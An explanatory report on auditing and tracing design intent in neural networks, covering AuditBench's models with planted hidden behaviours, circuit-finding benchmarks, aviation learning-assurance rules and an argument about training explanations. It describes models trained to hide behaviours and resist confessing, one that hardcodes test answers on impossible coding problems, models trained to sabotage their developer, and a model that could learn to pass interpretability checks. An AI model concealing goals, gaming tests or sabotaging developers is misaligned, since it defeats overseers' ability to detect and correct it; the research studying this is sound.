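Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, varied the training more. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained half the models on example conversations showing the behaviour and half on documents describing it, then trained all of them to resist confessing to it.

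An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if at least one was right. The table gives the agent's overall success rate with some of the tools. In the three most successful setups, another model generated a wide range of prompts for the agent.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Make the model continue plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
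| Make it write the user's message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choose the first words of its reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Read summaries of another agent's test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjust its activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without examining the model's internals, largely by getting it to reproduce something like its training data. One model gave Anthropic's researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally. When the agent made it write the user's messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed.

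Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They didn't help with the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and been trained with a penalty for confessing. On these models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

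Sometimes the agents had the evidence but didn't know how to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers to the tests. A feature-finding tool identified features for the format of programming contests, which was a useful clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

### Networks compiled from programs

The people who planted these behaviours knew what they had trained for, but not which circuits resulted. For a few small networks, researchers know the circuit too. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so that researchers can test interpretability methods on networks they already understand.

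Compiled networks look unnatural because most of their weights are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) produced 86 networks that are more realistic by training each one to follow a known circuit. During training, they applied activation patching to a part of the network and to the circuit step it was supposed to match, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also penalised the network if patching a part that was supposed to do nothing changed the network's output. Without this second penalty, parts outside the intended circuit helped compute the output.

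They then tested how well five circuit-finding methods recovered the known circuits. ACDC, which removes connections and checks what changes, did best overall, but it was statistically tied with a method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients. A simpler version of that method did poorly. On one network, however, ACDC did worse than every method except the simpler version.

Some of the misses are systematic. A lift door might reopen if either a light beam or a pressure mat detects a passenger. If a technician disconnects only one sensor, the door still reopens, so that sensor seems unnecessary, whichever one it is. Disconnecting both and then reconnecting only one at a time shows that each can reopen the door. But this second test would miss both sensors on a door that reopens only when both detect a passenger, because neither can reopen it alone.

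*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that circuit-finding methods have the same problem. Methods that remove connections fully recover the parts of a circuit that need all their inputs, but find only some or none of the connections where any one input is enough. Methods that restore connections do the reverse. An assessor who sees a circuit with no backup route should therefore ask whether the researchers tested it by removing or restoring connections.

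Other researchers try to recover the program itself. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover programs from compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30% of them exactly, and more than 70% of its programs did the same thing as the originals, so many worked correctly but differed from what the programmer had written. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, often recovered simple programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way, so finding a readable program in a model isn't evidence that anyone wrote it.

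Even a compiled network can contain parts that serve no purpose the programmer had in mind. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the compiler's rules for assigning operations to layers often produce more layers than the program needs.

### What a winning auditor still doesn't know

Anthropic trained the model in the Oxford game as a practice target for auditors, but a company that wanted a model to flatter its graders could have trained exactly the same weights. An auditor might correctly find that training pushed the model to please reward models, list all 47 preferences it acts on, and still reasonably but wrongly conclude that Anthropic wanted a flatterer.

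Someone examining the finished model also can't tell from its weights what the team decided against. The fake paper about reward models listed 52 preferences, and the team trained the model to act on 47. They might have rejected the other five, forgotten them, or kept them back for a test. She can't find out what the team assumed, either. They presumably expected the model to treat the fake paper as true of its own training. The activations may show that it did, but not that the team was relying on it.

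Training can also push a model towards something that nobody wanted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, from very little evidence, that the user's first language wasn't English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original languages.

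This impressive investigation recovered what training had pushed Claude towards. But an investigator who took that to be the developers' purpose would wrongly conclude that they wanted Claude to guess people's native languages, when they had only made a mistake with a dataset.

### Is that enough to find danger?

If the only goal is to catch dangerous models, the reason for their training doesn't seem to matter, because we should stop using any model that is trying to sabotage its developer. Such models can be found. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an AI agent audit a set of models together. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This was an easier test than AuditBench because the saboteurs hadn't learned to hide what they were doing,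 but the auditors didn't need to know anything about rejected alternatives.

Other behaviours are harder to classify. One of the AuditBench models withholds information when a user might harm an animal. An animal charity might want this in its chatbot, while a pest control company would consider it a fault. The auditor has to know what the developer wanted the model to do, which the developer can tell her in a page or two without giving a reason for any circuit. So she needs to know somewhat more than what training pushed towards to find danger, but far less than a full design rationale.

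The reply is weaker when the auditor finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that the audit would detect it 22.2% of the time, the average for the hardest AuditBench models. Suppose also that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour is

(0.1 × 0.778) / (0.1 × 0.778 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08

The audit has reduced the risk from 10% to about 8%. If the audit had the best tool's overall success rate of 58%, the risk would fall to about 4.5%.

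Training records can help more than better tools for reading the network. In the Oxford game, agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the fake documents, often found them almost immediately. Agents that could search all the data did worse because they assumed the problem came from later stages of training and mostly searched those. If the developer's records and a note on which parts to read first are available, an assessor should ask for both before trying to work out a model's purpose from its weights.

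## Whether the objective and data can stand in for design intent

An assessor of ordinary software knows to ask for requirements at several levels, the code, and traces between them. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) tries to identify the equivalent records for software that contains a neural network. It covers only networks that learn from labelled examples in a fixed dataset, but its proposal is detailed enough to show where the difficulties are.

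### A dataset instead of low-level requirements

The lift engineers could write a low-level requirement for their timeout, but nobody can write one for recognising obstacles in a city, Aravantinos and Diehl's example of a high-level requirement. If engineers could break that task into steps precise enough to code, they could write the program by hand and wouldn't need a network. Computer vision researchers tried to write such programs for decades, and networks outperformed them.

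Aravantinos and Diehl therefore list everything the training software needs to produce the network: the training dataset, the architecture, and what they call the learning configuration, which includes the objective, the learning rate, the random seed, and the software and hardware versions. Together these determine the weights, so Aravantinos and Diehl use them in place of the low-level requirements.

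This preserves only one of the two functions of a low-level requirement. A programmer can write code from "Reopen the door after 200 ms without a message", and a tester can check the code against it. A random seed of 1234 helps determine the weights, but no set of weights could violate it. Aravantinos and Diehl accept that their scheme has no low-level tests, because it has no low-level requirements to test against.

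### One-way streets and roundabouts

The developers also need a reason for each image in the dataset. If the system is for cities, all the images will show cities, so tracing them directly to the high-level requirement would give the same justification for every image. Aravantinos and Diehl propose an extra document, the domain coverage model, which divides the setting into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. The developers then trace each image to a part and each part to the requirement.

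An engineer might then notice that the dataset has 4,000 images of one-way streets and three of roundabouts. A part with thousands of images is probably too broad to reveal gaps, and if most parts have hardly any images, the division is too fine for the dataset to cover. Writing the model can also expose disagreements about the requirement, such as whether a motorway inside the city limits counts as urban.

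The computer safety conference SAFECOMP rejected the paper, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the anonymous reviews as an appendix. One reviewer objected that tracing data to requirements "does not give any confidence" that the trained network will meet them.

No trace can do this alone, because a programmer can link the timeout to the right requirement and still type 2,000 instead of 200. But the lift's trace leads an assessor to a line of code, where she can read which number the programmer typed. The dataset's trace leads her to a photograph of a roundabout. The photograph is evidence that the developers thought about roundabouts, but she can't tell from it what the network learned, which supports the reviewer's point.

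### Recording what the engineers tried

Aravantinos and Diehl also considered tracing each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. They dismissed this as irrelevant in practice because nobody could interpret the role of a single neuron, so a reviewer would not understand the link. They advised developers to trace the engineers' decisions instead, since people can understand those.

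Engineers mostly arrive at an architecture by trying one, testing it and trying another. Aravantinos and Diehl want them to keep every version, link it to the previous one, and justify the change with a measure of quality suited to the task. Under such a measure, mistaking a car for a pedestrian might be acceptable while the reverse is not. In a hypothetical case, a team might record that it chose eight layers for a detector because that version missed 6% of pedestrians, while the six-layer version missed 9%.

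This is design rationale because it includes a rejected alternative and the reason for rejecting it. It also departs from Parnas and Clements' advice to present the final design as if it had been planned from the start. Aravantinos and Diehl think the series of changes is often the only way to understand why a network ended up as it did.

They admit that a team could cheat by submitting only the final version and claiming it worked the first time. A regulator could require everyone to start from a catalogue of simple networks and add one layer at a time, but some networks improve only after several layers are added. Even an honest record justifies only the choice of eight layers, not anything those layers learned.

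### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation has gone furthest in turning such ideas into rules, and its experts describe the problem similarly. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee drafting a standard for machine learning in aviation, contrasts software that humans design for other humans with a low-level design that a machine develops and that nobody can trace directly to the system's purpose.

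Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that an important check on ordinary software also doesn't work for neural networks. Testers normally look for code that no test has run, since it may not serve any requirement. But every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

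The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has responded with what it calls learning assurance. Developers have to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the network meets its requirements and works on inputs that weren't in its training data. They list the requirements for the component that contains the network and define the conditions it will operate in, such as a range of altitudes. They then trace these conditions to the ones defined for the whole system.

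A consultation draft of this guidance from EASA goes into more detail about training. Developers should be able to trace each dataset to its sources through every processing step. They should document how they chose the model type and objective, and how the objective relates to the performance they want. To find gaps in the data, they might divide the operating conditions into boxes, such as one for each combination of altitude and time of day, and count the examples in each, much like a domain coverage model with numbers. Finally, they test the trained network against its requirements.

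The draft also asks for a guarantee that the network will do about as well in service as it did in development. According to one formula from statistical learning theory, the gap between the two error rates is, with probability 1 − δ, less than

√[(*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N*]

where *N* is the number of training examples and *d* measures how flexible the model is. If *d* is 1 million, *N* is 10 million and δ is 1%, the limit is 0.55. A network that was wrong 2% of the time in development could then be wrong more than half the time in service without breaking the guarantee. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples. The draft concedes that such limits are often too high to be useful for neural networks, and suggests that developers might get better ones from a large set of separate test data.

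Developers also have to work out much of the method themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into documents about the network, and on keeping the two traceable to each other.

The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is not finished. In 2025 the committee hoped to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also exclude aviation's two most safety-critical assurance levels.

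Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries the draft emphasises the development process over the finished network. The agency has preferred to learn from individual projects, such as a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network's design and intended use, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how the company could show that the network complies with the rules.

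In June, EASA (2026) invited comments on a draft that would extend its guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no human present. The automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, also covers data, safety requirements for AI, and the argument that the system is safe.

These schemes mostly involve tracing what goes into a network and testing what comes out. EASA also wants developers to be able to explain the network's behaviour to some extent, and expects additional safety measures where they can't. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September, however, EASA (2026) wrote that it may be hard to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level, as engineers do for conventional systems.

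### The substitution argument

Aravantinos and Diehl had a good reason in 2018 for not tracing weights to training data, but it is weaker now. Researchers can say what some circuits do, and Chen and colleagues traced a copying circuit to the training text that made it form sooner. Perhaps, then, assessors could have traces inside the network after all. The argument would go like this:

1. A safety argument needs a link from each part of a system to a requirement that justifies it.
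2. The training objective and data express the requirements.
3. The training objective and data explain the circuits.
4. So explaining a circuit by the objective and data links it to the requirements, which is the work that design intent does for an ordinary part.

This substitution argument is appealing because it would let an assessor treat a network much like any other software. The network's developer could write "this circuit exists because it lowered the error on these images" where a programmer would cite a requirement number.

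### Does every part need a requirement?

The first premise is too strong, because Innocuity in the Overarching Properties allows harmless parts that no requirement calls for. Sometimes an assessor can ignore the parts altogether. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes checking a network that replaces a set of lookup tables. The developers divide the possible inputs into a finite grid, run the network on every point, compare its outputs with the tables and store every deviation. They then know exactly how the network performs on that grid, whatever its circuits are like.

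This works because someone can list all the inputs. A camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has about 10^3,010 possible versions, so nobody can check a pedestrian detector this way.

Another way to avoid the premise is to treat the whole network as one part. The draft aviation standard does something like this by grouping models and their data processing into a "machine learning constituent", which counts as a single entity for assurance. It is easy to link a requirement to the whole constituent, but that link can't help anyone find a function inside the network that no requirement calls for. The premise is therefore reasonable where tests can't cover all the inputs and such a function could hurt someone, as with vision systems and large language models.

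### Ten wheelchair users

A network can score well on its objective while completely failing a requirement, because the objective is usually an average. This weakens the second premise, that the objective and data are another way of writing the requirements.

Suppose a pedestrian detector trains on 10,000 pictures of pedestrians, ten of whom use wheelchairs. One version gives a probability of 0.99 that a pedestrian is present for everyone except the wheelchair users, for whom it gives 0.01. Its average error, using −ln *p*, is

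(9,990 × 0.010 + 10 × 4.605) / 10,000 ≈ 0.015

Another version gives 0.98 for everyone, and its average error is 0.020. The objective therefore favours the version that misses every wheelchair user.

The developers can fix this by counting each wheelchair user 100 times, which raises the first version's average error to 0.43 while the second's stays at 0.020. They can do the same for any group they care about, so a carefully chosen objective can come much closer to the requirement. But someone has to think of wheelchair users first, because the objective doesn't indicate which groups need extra weight.

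A model may fail to meet a requirement even when its training data match that requirement exactly. Biderman and colleagues imagine developers who want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as official employment statistics record them. Matching the share of women in the training images to those statistics doesn't achieve this, and neither does any existing training method.

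Training data also contain patterns that nobody required. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a text in which a model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. Developers who train a model on many such texts to improve its maths will also teach it to talk like a pirate. Nobody could tell from the texts alone which of the two behaviours was required.

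So the objective and data are better described as an attempt to meet the requirements than as a statement of them. A defender of the argument could agree but say the attempt is often good enough.

### How far the explanation reaches

The third premise, that the objective and data can stand in for design intent, is partly true of some circuits. The objective and data explain why the adding network uses waves, but not why it uses frequency 14. They also explain when a copying head formed, though probably not why that particular head became one. Nobody has an explanation for the great majority of circuits in large models.

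Ordinary design rationale has limits too. The lift engineers could explain why they chose 200 ms over 100 or 500, but probably not why they didn't choose 201. The defender could point this out, but it only justifies leaving harmless differences unexplained, and the difference between counting brackets and checking how they are nested is not harmless.

Developers might build networks that are easier to explain. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) recommend modular networks that log which circuits produced each output and keep a history of their internal representations. A regulator could then check, for example, whether a decision rule is discriminatory. Sengupta and colleagues work for an AI company and describe a plan, not a working system. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a convincing explanation fails under scrutiny and gives auditors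 false confidence.

Human checking may not solve this. A contribution to *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people corrected traces that a program had generated for ordinary software. The researchers expected people to improve the traces, but the results contradicted this expectation. Checking a trace from a circuit to thousands of training images is unlikely to be any easier.

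Better tools might solve many of these practical problems. But even if researchers could correctly explain every circuit in a network by its objective and data, the conclusion wouldn't follow.

### Pedestrians on zebra crossings

Suppose a carmaker needs a detector that recognises pedestrians anywhere on a city street, so that its cars can brake for them. Its engineers train a network on 10,000 images, half of which contain a pedestrian. Most of the pedestrian images come from cameras at zebra crossings, so 4,750 of the 5,000 show the pedestrian on a crossing. Only 250 of the 5,000 images without a pedestrian show a crossing.

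In these data, 95% of images with a crossing contain a pedestrian, compared with 5% of images without one. A crossing is therefore strong evidence of a pedestrian, and the network develops a circuit that responds to the stripes and raises the pedestrian score.

Now someone steps into the road at dusk. The indistinct shape alone makes a pedestrian four times as likely as not. If the network treats the two clues as independent and combines them in the way that best fits the training data, it produces the following results.

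| Where the person is | Odds of a pedestrian | Probability | Does the car brake above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a crossing | 4 × 19 = 76 to 1 | 99% | Yes |
| Away from a crossing | 4 ÷ 19 = 0.21 to 1 | 17% | No |

An investigator could explain this circuit thoroughly and get every link right, even though the car still doesn't brake for the person in the road. Removing the circuit lowers the score for pedestrians on crossings. Retraining without the link between crossings and pedestrians produces a network that lacks the circuit. Data attribution leads to the images with crossings. Those images trace to "crossings" in the domain coverage model, which traces to the requirement to detect pedestrians on city streets.

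The explanation would have been just as good if the circuit had detected heads and legs, since that circuit would also have formed because it lowered the error on the images the engineers chose. The objective and data explain circuits the engineers wanted and circuits they didn't in the same way, so this kind of explanation can't justify either.

Design intent is different because it can both explain a part and offer a justification for it. The lift engineers chose 200 ms because they believed it would keep the door from moving more than 100 mm blind. That belief partly explains the number, and it is also a claim about the requirement, which an assessor can check with a little arithmetic. Gradient descent changed the detector's weights because of slopes in the error on 10,000 images, without any judgement about people away from crossings.

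In ordinary code, too, a cause that involves no such judgement isn't a justification. If a programmer accidentally types 2,000 instead of 200, the slip fully explains the number, but no assessor would accept the slip as a reason to keep it.

### Isn't the explanation what exposed the fault?

A defender of the substitution argument can fairly reply that anyone who reads "this circuit exists because 95% of the training pedestrians were on crossings" will see that something is wrong. The problem might otherwise go unnoticed, since the detector would do well on test images from the same cameras. The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to collect new images in which crossings are equally common with and without pedestrians. The crossing then stops being a clue, so the person at dusk gets a probability of 80% on or off a crossing, and the car brakes.

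This is all true, and it's the best argument for giving assessors training explanations. But the reader sees the problem because she already knows the car must brake for people anywhere on the street. If the carmaker had wanted a warning light for crossings only, the same circuit with the same history might have been acceptable. She has to learn the requirement from somewhere other than the explanation, because she needs it to judge the explanation.

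The defender might then restrict the argument to good training data. If the images represent every situation the requirement covers, a circuit that lowers the error on them should serve the requirement. This would help, but it is hard to establish that the images cover every situation. A domain coverage model might have revealed the gap if it had a category for pedestrians away from crossings, but its engineers could easily have divided streets by width and traffic instead. Even after fixing that gap, they might discover that most of the pedestrians were photographed in daylight.

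A better justification would come from testing what the circuits do. The engineers could paste the same pedestrians onto images of plain road and check whether the score falls. They could then examine the circuits that still respond and test whether these depend on the person's shape. For this they need to know the requirement and the mechanism, but not how training produced the mechanism. The training history is most useful for deciding what to test first.

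### What each source can supply

The detector also shows how the parts of a design rationale divide among the evidence an assessor might have.

| What the assessor wants | Circuit analysis | Training explanation | Developers' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the circuit does, such as responding to stripes | What training favoured | What the detector is for |
| Rejected alternatives | None | What else training could have produced, if someone trains more networks | Data, architectures and settings that the team tried or considered |
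| Assumptions | Conditions the circuit depends on | Patterns in the data that training relied on | What the team expected of the streets and the data |
| Absence of unneeded functions | Some unneeded circuits, though a search can miss others | Hints about where to look | A list of the functions that are needed |

Some of these entries look alike but address different questions. The training explanation shows that the network relied on pedestrians being on crossings, but the engineers never assumed that pedestrians would be. The engineers may have assumed that a person looks much the same to a camera wherever that person stands, and they could be right about this and still build a bad detector.

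The last row matters most for circuit research. To find a function that nobody needs, an assessor has to compare what the network does with what the developers wanted. The developers' records document what they wanted, and tests and circuit analysis are currently the main ways to learn what the network does. Blind audits have shown how incomplete the resulting account of the network can be.

### Reasons for the choices people did make

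Nobody designed the crossing circuit, but people chose the cameras, and an assessor can ask them why. Suppose they wrote: "We used images from crossing cameras because the city had already labelled them. We considered filming from cars and rejected it as too expensive. We assume that a detector trained on these images will work elsewhere on the street." This is an ordinary design rationale. The assumption in its last sentence is false, and the assessor can test it before anyone finds a circuit.

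European law already requires some reasoning of this kind. Two annexes of the EU's AI Act, Annex IV for high-risk systems and Annex XI for general-purpose models such as large language models, require developers to document the key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made", and what the system or model is designed to optimise. "Rationale" here refers to choices that people made, so a developer can comply by explaining the choice of data, architecture and objective, without having a reason for any circuit.

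The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were also originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for aviation in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

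Developers of language models also publish what they want their models to do. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Both give reasons for many of their instructions, so they contain more rationale than a typical list of requirements. An auditor who finds a circuit that makes a model flatter its users can check the document to see whether the developer wanted flattery, which she might otherwise have to guess.

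Anthropic also uses its constitution in training, so the document is one of the causes of Claude's behaviour as well as a standard for judging it. A model can train on a text that forbids flattery and still learn to flatter, in which case the text helps explain the model's behaviour even though the behaviour violates it. A statement about behaviour also doesn't specify which circuits should produce it, just as "detect pedestrians" doesn't specify whether to look for legs or stripes.

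### Choosing what a model learns from each example

Goodfire wants developers to make some of these internal choices as well, an approach it calls intentional design. Developers would use interpretability tools during training to see what the model is about to learn from each example, then decide what to keep.

In the pirate example, Goodfire starts with the gradient, the list of slopes that training follows. It compares the gradient with the direction that represents each feature inside the model, giving more weight to features that are more active, and averages the result over the text. This produces a list of the features that training on the example would strengthen. Some concern maths, some concern pirate speech, and others reflect incidental traits of the text, such as encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

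A developer who wants a model to learn only the maths can't do this by deleting the pirate directions from the gradient. Training on the text still rewards talking like a pirate, so the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire says other methods avoid this problem, and that the principle is not to fight gradient descent. Eventually, it would like a language model with a constitution to look at every training example and decide what the model being trained should learn from it.

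If this worked, it would supply much of what the substitution argument lacks. The carmaker's engineers could see that training on an image would strengthen a feature for stripes, and decide against it because the detector has to work away from crossings. Their record about the inside of the network would then contain a rejected alternative and a reason that refers to the requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl assumed that engineers either could write the low-level requirements or couldn't, but Goodfire points to the many options between accepting any algorithm that gives the right outputs and writing the program by hand. "Use the person's shape and not the road markings" is one of these, because a circuit could violate it even though it isn't detailed enough for anyone to code a detector from.

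So far the evidence is thin. Goodfire admits that the pirate case is a toy example which developers could handle in other ways, and that its current techniques mostly shape fairly simple behaviours and rewire small circuits. The approach also depends on developers labelling features correctly, and on those labels staying accurate as training changes the model. Biderman and colleagues think it is harder to design a training procedure that reliably produces chosen properties than to predict what training will do or correct it along the way, and researchers can't yet do either of the easier tasks for most properties. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the idea, since interpretability is its business, and it announced a new round of investment in February 2026.

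If a language model makes the choices, its log will contain millions of small decisions that no person has read. The reasons in the log might come from a constitution that people wrote, but an assessor would have to check whether the model applied it properly.

Using interpretability tools during training could also spoil them as an independent check afterwards, because a model might learn to pass the tools' checks without losing the unwanted behaviour. Goodfire reports an experiment in which this didn't happen. Goodfire rewarded a model using a detector of made-up facts applied to a frozen copy of the model, and the detector still worked on the trained model after up to billions of tokens of training. Goodfire also suggests training with some tools and testing with others, but this helps less if the tools share assumptions about how networks represent things, as Goodfire acknowledges the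 most successful ones so far do.
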